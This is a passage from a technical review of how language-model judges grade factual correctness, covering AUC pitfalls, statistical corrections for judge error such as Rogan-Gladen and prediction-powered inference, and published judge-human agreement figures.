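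A high AUC does not guarantee accurate verdicts. A judge that gave every correct answer a score of 0.40 and every incorrect one 0.30 would have a perfect AUC of 1, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it would reject everything. *Schroedinger's Threshold: When the AUC doesn't predict Accuracy* (2024) examines this problem in checkers tested on the *TRUE* data. Setting the threshold on labeled answers fixes this, but those answers must be similar to the ones the judge will grade later.

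AUC also does not depend on the share of correct answers, which is a strength when comparing judges and a weakness when using their verdicts. If θ is the share of answers that are truly correct, the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-\theta)}{\text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\,(1-\theta)}$$

The AUC of a judge with a given TPR and FPR doesn't depend on how many of the answers are correct, but the share of its accepted answers that are wrong does. The verdicts of the earlier judge, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20, have an AUC of 0.875. If half of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 475 correct and 100 incorrect ones, so 17% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the questions are harder and only a tenth of the answers are correct, it accepts 95 correct and 180 incorrect ones, so 65% are wrong. If its verdicts served as a reward, most of the reward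 on the harder questions would go to incorrect answers.

When researchers pool answers to different questions, a judge can also have a high AUC without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. For example, a model might answer an easy question correctly nine times out of ten and a hard one once in ten. A judge that gave 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one would have an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 answers. It would be useless for GRPO, which compares answers to the same question, because those answers would all get the same score.

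Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) largely avoid this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They study reward models, which score answers as a signal for training. For each prompt, they collect 32 answers from the same model, and a program checks whether each answer is correct. Before computing the AUC, they rescale the scores for each prompt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. They also drop most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct.

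Frick and colleagues instead show a language-model judge one correct and one incorrect answer to the same prompt and count how often it prefers the correct one. With one grading prompt, Claude 3.5 chose correctly in 81% of pairs on a harder version of MMLU, but in only 63% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its average over five benchmarks was 68%, and 59% with another grading prompt. A pooled AUC can't replace such a test, and *BUMP* found that checkers ranked differently by ROC-AUC than by how often they scored the flawed version of a summary lower than the original.

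### The other use of AUC: testing a model's confidence

Papers on language-model judges also report an AUC that is easily confused with the one described above. In research on uncertainty, the score comes from the model that answers the question, for example the probability it gave to its own words. The judge supplies the labels:

| Purpose | Source of the scores | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
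| Testing a judge | the judge | people |
| Testing a measure of confidence | the answering model or models | often a judge |

If the judge's labels are right, an AUC of 0.80 in the second row means that a correct answer has the higher confidence in 80% of pairs. It is not evidence about the judge's quality. Hamidieh and colleagues use AUC this way to test an estimate of a model's uncertainty against labels from Llama 3 70B. They base the estimate on how much the model's repeated answers differ from each other and from other models' answers.

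Errors in the labels distort such an AUC, and Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out how. Suppose first that the label errors have nothing to do with the confidence score. Let *a* be the share of accepted answers that are truly correct, and *b* the share of rejected answers that are truly incorrect. A pair that the labels present as one correct and one incorrect answer is what it seems with probability *ab*, and is the wrong way round with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Otherwise both answers are of the same kind, and the score orders them by chance. Their formula then simplifies to

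$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a + b - 1)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Label errors of this kind pull every AUC toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the order of the confidence measures stays the same. Santilli and colleagues call the estimate "unbiased", but this is true only of the order, not of the AUC values. An AUC measured with imperfect labels also depends on the share of correct answers, although the true AUC doesn't. With labels from the judge described above, a confidence measure with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of 0.73 if half the answers were correct and 0.60 if a tenth were.

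The distortion is worse if the labels and the confidence score share a bias, and answer length is the clearest case. A common confidence measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers get lower confidence. Some automatic graders also penalize length. ROUGE-L, for instance, measures the overlap between an answer and the reference, and its most common version lowers the score of an answer with many extra words. A long correct answer then gets both low confidence and the label "incorrect", so the low confidence counts as a successful prediction of an error.

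Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures with seven ways of labeling answers for correctness, across four datasets and four models. The ranking of the measures depended on the labeling method. Answer length, which contains no information about facts, performed comparably to proper confidence measures when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when language models judged the answers.

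To test which automatic labels could be trusted, four people labeled each of 450 answers to short factual questions. A prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed best with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, and neither showed a clear length bias. The annotators were told to compare each answer only with the reference and not to use their own knowledge. The result is therefore evidence that these judges compare texts well, but weaker evidence about judges that have no reference.

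Even a good judge may share other biases with a confidence measure. Santilli and colleagues mention writing style, and warn against using the same model both to label answers and to measure confidence. Measures like that of Hamidieh and colleagues carry a related risk because they treat agreement between models as a sign of confidence. If the judge shares a popular misconception with those models, it may accept the wrong answer they agree on, and the measure will then look better than it is.

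### Correcting a benchmark score for the judge's errors

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can estimate a model's true accuracy from the share of its answers that the judge accepts. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, where a share of positive results has to become an estimate of how many people are ill. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the sensitivity (the TPR), *q*<sub>0</sub> the specificity, and θ the true accuracy. The judge accepts a share *q*<sub>1</sub> of the correct answers and 1 − *q*<sub>0</sub> of the incorrect ones, so the total share *p* that it accepts is

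$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Subtracting 1 − *q*<sub>0</sub> from both sides leaves θ(*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1) on the right, which gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge accepts 60% of a model's answers, with *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.80 and *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.95, the corrected estimate is 0.40/0.75, or 53%. The denominator is Youden's J. When J is near 0, the correction becomes very large because the judge's verdicts contain almost no information. If a judge is worse than chance, it makes sense to reverse its verdicts first.

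Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show in which direction the uncorrected score is wrong. It is too high when the true accuracy is below

$$\frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)}$$

and too low when it is above. At low accuracy there are many wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake, and at high accuracy there are many right ones for it to reject. In their main example, with *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.7 and *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, the turning point is 75%. For *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.80 and *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.95 it is 80%, and a model with a true accuracy of 10% would score 27.5%. Hard benchmarks can therefore flatter weak models considerably.

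In practice *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are themselves estimates, from a calibration set that both people and the judge have graded. With *n* answers graded only by the judge, and *m*<sub>1</sub> correct and *m*<sub>0</sub> incorrect answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

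Only the first term shrinks when the judge grades more answers, because the others depend on the human labels. With 1,000 answers graded by the judge and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected score of 53% is about ±7 points. Millions more verdicts from the judge would only reduce it to about ±6 points. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected score of 60% is ±3 points, which excludes 53%.

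The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes a slight adjustment for small samples. In their simulations, it contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while the ordinary interval almost never contained it except near the turning point.

They say that an interval less than ten points wide needs about 200 human labels, in an example where *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.7, *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and the judge accepts 30% of the answers. This is a favorable case because false positives alone could account for all 30%, so the corrected accuracy is 0 and the part of the interval below 0 is cut off. For the same judge and a true accuracy of 50%, the variance formula requires about 640 labels, half of them for correct answers. The better judge, with *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.80 and *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.95, needs about 260 at a similar accuracy.

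Researchers can save some labels by using unequal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten of each, then collect more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For the better judge at an acceptance rate of 60%, their rule gives about four incorrect answers for every three correct ones. However, people must label answers to find out which are correct, so reaching this ratio may require labels beyond those in the calibration set.

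The number of labels needed depends on their purpose. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's FPR is below 1% takes about 300 answers that people have labeled incorrect, and the judge must accept none of them. An AUC of 0.84, measured on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, has a margin of error of about ±0.06. For choosing among judges, Collot and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labels in their simulations. The checks on 100 or 200 answers that many papers report are thus large enough to detect a bad judge, but too small to show which of two good judges is better.

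### How many human labels a judge can save

If people have to label answers anyway, they could grade a random sample of the model's answers and ignore the judge. The judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate of the model's accuracy more precise for the same number of human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not always do this. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues show that both must be above about 85% before the correction can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, and even then it does so only when the model's true accuracy is in a middle range. When both are 90%, that range is about 17% to 83%.

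Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels to correct the judge's acceptance rate. The judge grades a large set of answers, and both the judge and people grade a small random sample. The estimate is the judge's acceptance rate on the large set, plus the human acceptance rate minus the judge's on the small sample. If the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 answers, and on 200 others it accepts 120 where people accept 107, the estimate is 60% − 6.5%, or 53.5%. A refined version, which Dorner and colleagues analyze, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate poorly with the human labels. With the best choice of weight, it is at least as precise as using human labels alone.

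The table gives approximate 95% intervals from the formulas of Lee and colleagues and Dorner and colleagues. It assumes 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers, unlimited verdicts, and again a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20:

| True accuracy | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±4.2 points | ±7.1 points | ±3.6 points |
| 53% | ±6.9 points | ±5.8 points | ±4.5 points |
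| 95% | ±3.0 points | ±4.3 points | ±2.5 points |

Prediction-powered inference is the better choice if the labeled answers are a random sample of those under test. Often they are not, because researchers reuse labels from one model's answers to test the next model. Suppose *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.7, *q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9, and the new model is right 50% of the time. Prediction-powered inference gives 40% if the labeled answers come from a model that was right 25% of the time, and 60% if they come from one that was right 75% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 50% in both cases, as Lee and colleagues emphasize, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates.

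That advantage depends on the error rates staying the same for the new model. They may change if its answers are longer, more fluent or more persuasive, as a policy's answers can become during training. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows the TPR and FPR to differ between groups of answers, in a statistical model that estimates accuracy while accounting for the judge's errors. Each added group needs its own human labels.

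Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any correction can achieve. They consider methods that are unbiased, use yes-or-no verdicts and take their human labels from a random sample. However many verdicts the judge provides, such a method can make *n* human labels worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between verdict and human label. In the table, the 200 labels are worth up to about 270, 480 and 300 respectively. If the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the model is right (and at least half the time), ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at best double the value of the human labels. This is the situation at the frontier, where an older model grades a newer and better one. When the model is wrong on only 5% of questions and the judge errs on 6% of its answers, a large part of the judge's rejections may be its own mistakes.

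The gains were even lower on real benchmarks. Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on MMLU and one judge, GPT-4, on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far below two on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain slightly.

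The MMLU judges had to know the answers themselves. A judge given a good reference answer has an easier task than the model it grades, so the limit is higher. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, by a factor of up to twenty. Judges therefore save the most human work where people have already written reliable reference answers.

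## How closely judges agree with people on factual correctness

Published rates of agreement between judges and people range from less than 50% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the judges graded. On short answers with a reliable reference, good judges now match the human label about 95% of the time, which is close to how often two people agree. Agreement is much lower on long answers, partly right answers, and answers that researchers picked because judges disagreed about them.

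### GPT-3.5 and the problem of long answers

The EVOUNA dataset of Wang and colleagues was an early large comparison, and its results are now mostly history because the judge was GPT-3.5. It contains answers from five systems to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Wang and colleagues labeled the answers themselves, and a second person relabeled up to 500 from each system and dataset. The table shows how often the judge and the second person agreed with the original human label:

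| System | Average length in tokens | Natural Questions: judge | Natural Questions: second person | TriviaQA: judge | TriviaQA: second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older retrieval system | 5 | 93.6% | 96.3% | 96.1% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 84.0% | 96.8% | 91.1% | 99.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 42 | 82.2% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 98.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 40 | 83.4% | 96.6% | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| Bing Chat | 50 | 69.5% | 95.5% | 85.2% | 99.8% |

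The second person agreed with the first about equally often on all five systems. The judge came close to this level of agreement only on very short answers. Across all systems, it agreed with people on 90% of answers of up to 35 tokens, 60% of those between 71 and 105 tokens, and 40% of those above 175 tokens.

On Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions, most of the judge's errors were rejections of correct answers. People accepted about 79% of these answers and the judge 54%. These rates and the 69.5% agreement imply that the judge accepted about 65% of the answers people accepted (TPR) and about 14% of those they rejected (FPR). Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human label was therefore only about 0.36, compared with 0.85 between the two people. The judge ranked Bing Chat last of the five systems, although people ranked it second.

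The comparison somewhat favored the human graders, who had detailed written guidelines, while the judge had a two-sentence prompt. But even when the judge reasoned first, it reached only 80% on these answers, far below the second person's 95.5%, so the prompt explains only part of the gap.

### Agreement and ranking in 2024

By 2024 the best judges agreed with people much more closely. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested nine judges on nine models' answers to TriviaQA questions. GPT-4 Turbo agreed best with the human labels (kappa 0.84), followed by the open model Llama 3 70B (0.79). The smaller Llama 3 8B had a kappa of only 0.62, even though it agreed with people on well over 80% of answers.

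GPT-4 Turbo's kappa was 12 points below the human level of about 0.96, but this probably overstates the gap. For the human level, three people graded one model's answers to 600 questions, and the paper compares each person with the majority vote of all three. When one person is outvoted, two of the three pairs of people disagree, but only one of the three people disagrees with the majority. Disagreement with the majority is therefore, on average, half as common as disagreement between two people, so a kappa of 0.96 against the majority corresponds to about 0.92 between two people. The language-model judges' labels were compared with those of a single person, so the fairer gap is about eight points.

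Two much cruder graders ranked the nine models at least as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. Substring matching ranked them as people did, except that it swapped two models. JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained for grading, did about as well. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both mixed up the models in third, fourth and fifth place. However, the cruder graders' kappas were up to 34 points lower.

This is possible because a grader that makes many errors still ranks the models correctly if its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same for every model. The evidence that crude graders rank models *better* is weak. It rests on the order of two or three models out of nine, and the prompts asked for brief answers, which suit substring matching. Agreement matters more when the scores themselves are of interest. Judges with a kappa above 0.80 mostly gave scores within five points of the human ones.

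A judge that does well on facts may do badly on other tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets. On QAGS, where people judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their source, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for single annotators against the combined human label. But GPT-4o's average kappa over all tasks with categorical labels was only 0.28. That average is a poor guide to how well GPT-4o grades facts, because it includes judgements of toxicity and medical safety, on some of which its kappa was near or below zero.

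### Judges tested in 2025 and 2026

The broadest comparison of judges for factual answers is the one by Han and colleagues, with 54 judges and 1,994 answers. The answers came from four language models, most of them working from retrieved documents. Three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference and graded it 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the average kappa between some of the judges and the individual annotators:

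| Grader | Kappa with a human annotator |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 |
| *Another human annotator* | *0.801* |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.785 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.005 |

The best judges agreed with a person about as well as another person did. Han and colleagues call four of them "super-consistent" because their kappas were more than one standard deviation above the human average. But they calculate that standard deviation from only three values, one for each pair of annotators, and the best judge's lead over the human level is about 0.01, so it is safer to say that these judges match people than that they exceed them.

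Surprisingly, GPT-5 ranked below Llama 3 70B, an open model released more than a year earlier. This result does not show that GPT-5 is worse at recognizing a correct answer.

Kappa also depends on how a judge uses the middle grade. A judge that grades partial answers more strictly than the annotators will agree with them less, even if its standard is defensible. The scoring method may also lower agreement, because each judge's score is the average of two gradings and can be 0.25 or 0.75, which no annotator could give. The judges might rank differently if the only labels were "correct" and "incorrect".

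In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on such binary labels. They collected 1,000 reasoning questions, each with a reference, one correct answer and one incorrect answer. At least two people labeled every answer, and a third settled disagreements. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, graded 95.8% of the answers correctly, GPT-4o 93.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 73.1%. Because half of the answers are correct, these figures equal the judges' balanced accuracy and the ROC-AUC computed from their verdicts (0.96, 0.93 and 0.73).

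Most of the questions concern mathematics or logic, and many answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. Factual answers in free text are more like those in a smaller group, where the judge had to decide whether two differently worded texts meant the same thing. In that group, Qwen3-32B was right 90.4% of the time, GPT-4o 85.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B 69.9%.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder test. They generated about 1.45 million answers, had five strong judges grade them, and looked for answers on which the judges split three to two. People then labeled a sample of these, and 1,000 answers remained in the final test. GPT-4o was the most accurate judge on these, at 72.6%. However, 709 of the 1,000 answers are incorrect, so a judge that rejected every answer would be 70.9% accurate.

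The hard set consists of answers that are difficult for the judges, so this result does not measure their accuracy on difficult questions in general. The selection also limits the scores. When five judges split three to two, at most three can be right, so the five could not average much more than 60%. They averaged 61% in the final test. GPT-4o was not one of the five, so this limit does not apply to it directly. Strong judges still make many errors on disputed answers, but the hard set does not measure how common such answers are.

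Two papers from 2026 report higher agreement on ordinary short answers. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and had one person label 50 answers per model for each type of question. The judge and the person agreed on 98.0% of answers to questions with a single correct answer and 99.3% of answers to questions with several acceptable answers. They agreed on every response to deliberately ambiguous questions, where the judge only had to recognize whether the model had committed to an answer.

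Hamidieh and colleagues checked Llama 3 70B's labels on 100 answers to questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and disagreed with fewer than six. On the two answers that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o had labeled differently, they agreed with GPT-4o both times.

Models newer than GPT-5 now serve as judges, and they may well agree with people more often. They have little room to improve on short answers, where agreement is already near 100%. On partial or disputed answers, GPT-5's results in the study by Han and colleagues are a reason to check a new judge against human labels rather than assume that a more capable model agrees better.

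### Sentences checked against a source

Some answers are too long for a single verdict, so judges grade them sentence by sentence. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a public competition for systems that write answers with citations. GPT-4o and human assessors judged whether the first passage cited in a sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all. This differs from grading against a reference, because a sentence can be true even if the cited passage doesn't support it.

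On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's grades. The table shows how the 6,742 pairs of grades were distributed:

| | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: no support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Human: partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Human: full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of the sentences (a kappa of about 0.33). GPT-4o was more lenient, giving the higher grade in 31% of cases and the lower one in 13%. If only full support counts as "correct", agreement rises to 74%, and GPT-4o accepts 75% of the sentences that the assessors accepted and 27% of those they rejected. Using these labels as a reward would often reinforce sentences that the assessors rejected.

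GPT-4o still ranked the 45 competing submissions much as the assessors did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 for one score and 0.89 for another. As with the crude graders in *Judging the Judges*, many individual errors can average out over a system's answers, but they don't average out in the same way for a policy rewarded for each answer.

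On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. The topics were different, so seeing the grade may not explain the whole increase. The result is still a reason for caution about audits in which human graders can see the judge's verdict, because seeing it may help them avoid careless mistakes but may also lead them to accept the judge's mistakes.

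### Why the figures differ

Answer length and the number of grades account for some of the largest differences in agreement. A short answer usually contains one claim to compare with the reference, while a long one may contain several, some right and some wrong. A middle grade adds another boundary on which graders can disagree, so 56% agreement on three grades is not directly comparable with 98% on two.

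Overall agreement also depends on the share of correct answers, as shown earlier. If a report gives only overall agreement, readers cannot tell how that agreement would change on a harder set of questions.

Researchers often remove doubtful questions before they measure agreement. Wang and colleagues dropped 529 of 3,610 questions (15%) from Natural Questions, mostly because the answers change over time or the reference was plainly wrong. They dropped only 3% from TriviaQA. Goloburda and colleagues had people check every question, and they edited or rejected 95 of the 592 meant to have a single answer. This is sensible for a clean test of the judge, but a training set that hasn't been filtered this way will contain such questions, and judges are likely to agree with people less often on them.

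People also agree less on such questions. The two graders in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, described earlier, agreed on 86% of answers, and most of their disagreements were about questions without one fixed answer. In EVOUNA, after the doubtful questions were removed, two people agreed on at least 95% of answers.

Many of the best agreement figures also come from small checks by the people who chose the judge. If Hamidieh and colleagues disagreed with their judge on five answers out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 2% to 11%. Researchers who check their own judge know the grading rules well, which makes their labels more consistent. But they also want the judge to work, which could unconsciously influence how they label borderline answers. Labels from independent graders who don't see the judge's verdict would be stronger evidence.

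### Errors in the human labels

Low agreement can also come from errors in the human labels. Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets in which people had labeled whether a text was factually consistent with its source. When the combined verdict of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 contradicted the original label, two of the researchers relabeled the example without seeing the original label or the models' verdict.

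The original label was wrong in 6% of the paraphrases, 8% of the factual claims, 17% of the summaries and 21% of the dialogue responses. The average was 13%, so a perfect judge would have agreed with only 87% of the original labels. The models contradicted the original label in 28% of all examples, and the authors judged the models correct in slightly less than half of those cases. Where the models were more than 95% confident, they were right over two-thirds of the time.

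Correcting the labels changed the ROC-AUC of the models considerably:

| Model | ROC-AUC, original labels | ROC-AUC, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| DeBERTa, trained on related tasks and then on these datasets | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DeBERTa, trained on these datasets only | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The prompted language models all scored higher against the corrected labels, while the two versions of DeBERTa, a much smaller model, scored lower. Nahum and colleagues had trained both versions on other examples from the same datasets, with the original labels. These models had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes, which raised their scores until the labels were corrected.

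The corrected figures probably overstate how well GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judge factual correctness. Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the labels that conflicted with the combined verdict of these two models, so every correction moved the labels toward that verdict. Where the models made the same error as the original annotators, the wrong label stayed in the data and the models' verdict still counted as correct. The corrected AUC of 0.93 is therefore probably too high, though the original 0.81 was almost certainly too low.

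The disputed cases were hard for people as well. The two authors' first labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.49, which rose to 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements. In most of the changes, one author had found an inconsistency that the other had missed. Untrained crowd workers agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.07 on 400 examples labeled by three workers each. "Human agreement" can thus refer to graders of very different quality, and a judge that often disagrees with crowd workers may be more accurate than they are.

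Thakur and colleagues found a similar problem with trained assessors. Another person regraded 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed. On the topics where the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's grades, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time, and otherwise chose a third grade. Some assessors had overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic.

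This is evidence that the 56% agreement understates GPT-4o's accuracy, but it comes from one person's grades, and that person still disagreed with GPT-4o on about half of the sentences. A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o on the same sentences (kappa of 0.60) much more than with the assessors (−0.20), but the two models may agree because both are right or because they make the same mistakes.

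The best-known claim that an automatic rater can be more accurate than people comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind. Their rater, SAFE, uses a language model to split a long answer into single facts and check each one with Google searches. It agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If that share holds for all the disagreements, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of the facts and the crowd workers on at least 21%, not counting facts where they agreed on a wrong label.

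The researchers' own labels were the standard in those 100 cases. The researchers had built SAFE, and like SAFE they could search the whole web, while the crowd workers had worked from Wikipedia. A careful worker could therefore label a fact unsupported because Wikipedia doesn't mention it, even if SAFE could find support elsewhere. The result is good evidence that SAFE was more accurate than these workers under these conditions, but it doesn't show that SAFE is more accurate than careful people with the same access to sources. To test that, independent experts would have to label a random sample of facts, including those on which SAFE and the workers agreed.

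## How verdicts depend on the reference answer

The highest agreement figures come from judges that had a reliable reference. A judge with a reference only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, while a judge without one has to know the answer or work it out. Yan and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, both ways on their balanced set of correct and incorrect answers. It graded 90% of them correctly with references and 74% without. Guessing would give 50%, so removing the references cut the judge's margin over guessing by two-fifths.

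### Questions that the judge can't answer itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge does worse on questions it would get wrong itself. They used 200 questions with long answers. Financial analysts wrote 160 of these, along with reference answers, and spent about an hour on each. The other 40 were the mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response and marked it incorrect if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

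Five of the six models also served as judges, in three conditions: with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table shows Cohen's kappa between some of the judges and the human label when the judge graded one response at a time:

| Judge | Questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | all | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
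| GPT-4o | those it answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | those it answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | all | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | those it answered wrongly | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | all | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | those it answered wrongly | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its verdicts were little better than chance unless it had a human-written reference. Its own wrong answer didn't help. The overall kappa of 0.47 largely hides this problem, probably in part because agreement with human labels also rises when a judge accepts more answers to easy questions than to hard ones.

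The kappas for these questions have margins of error of about ±0.14, and with a reworded prompt they were 0.10, 0.10 and 0.67. The 0.81 is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4o grades best on the questions it is least able to answer. But the gap between kappas with and without a human-written reference is much larger than these margins, and all five judges showed it.

In a second task, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair in which only one was correct. Krumdick and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its choice changed. Agreement was higher than in the first task, probably because the two responses often differed greatly in quality. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its kappa was 0.78 with no reference, 0.86 with its own answer as the reference and 0.92 with a human-written reference. On questions it couldn't answer, its kappa was 0.30,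 0.16 and 0.83 respectively.

A good reference can matter more than a strong judge. When grading single responses, Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more closely using human-written references (0.63) than GPT-4o did using its own answers as references (0.52). In the paired task, their F1 scores were about the same (0.85 for Qwen and 0.86 for GPT-4o).

The comparison somewhat favors the human-written references, because the annotators had the same references when they graded. Krumdick and colleagues also tested all five judges on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using GPT-4o's answers as references. The average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's correct answer and 0.69 with the human-written one, so about two-thirds of the gain came from having any correct reference. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check references written by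 a model instead of writing them from scratch.

These results are especially concerning for reference-free judges used in training. A judge about as capable as the policy tends to be unreliable on the same questions the policy still gets wrong.

### When the reference is wrong

Of the 40 MT-Bench references that Krumdick and colleagues checked, all written by GPT-4, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

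$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\,0(1-3) + (-1)(3-0) + 3(0-1)\,\bigr| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|-3-3| = 3$$

GPT-4 made a sign error in the second term, wrote 3 − 3 instead of −3 − 3, and got 0. Its reference therefore concludes that the three points lie on a line and form no triangle. A judge that follows this reference gives these labels:

| Answer | In truth | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The area is 3. | correct | 0 |
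| The area is 0, because the points lie on a line. | incorrect | 1 |

The label for "3" is a false negative and the label for "0" is a false positive, but false negatives are usually more common. Suppose a share ε of the references is wrong, equally often for correct and incorrect answers, and the judge compares texts perfectly. It then rejects every correct answer that it compares with a wrong reference, but it accepts a wrong answer only if that answer contains the same mistake as the reference. If a share *m* of the wrong answers to these questions does so, the judge's error rates relative to the truth are

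$$\text{TPR} = 1 - \varepsilon, \qquad \text{FPR} = \varepsilon\, m$$

With 5% wrong references and *m* = 20%, the TPR is 95% and the FPR is 1%. The share *m* will be higher if the references come from a model that makes the same mistakes as the policy.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges references that people had deliberately made slightly wrong while keeping their style. As expected, the judges then rejected many correct responses and accepted few incorrect ones. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from a different question. The judges presumably did better with the unrelated reference because its mismatch with the question is easy to detect.

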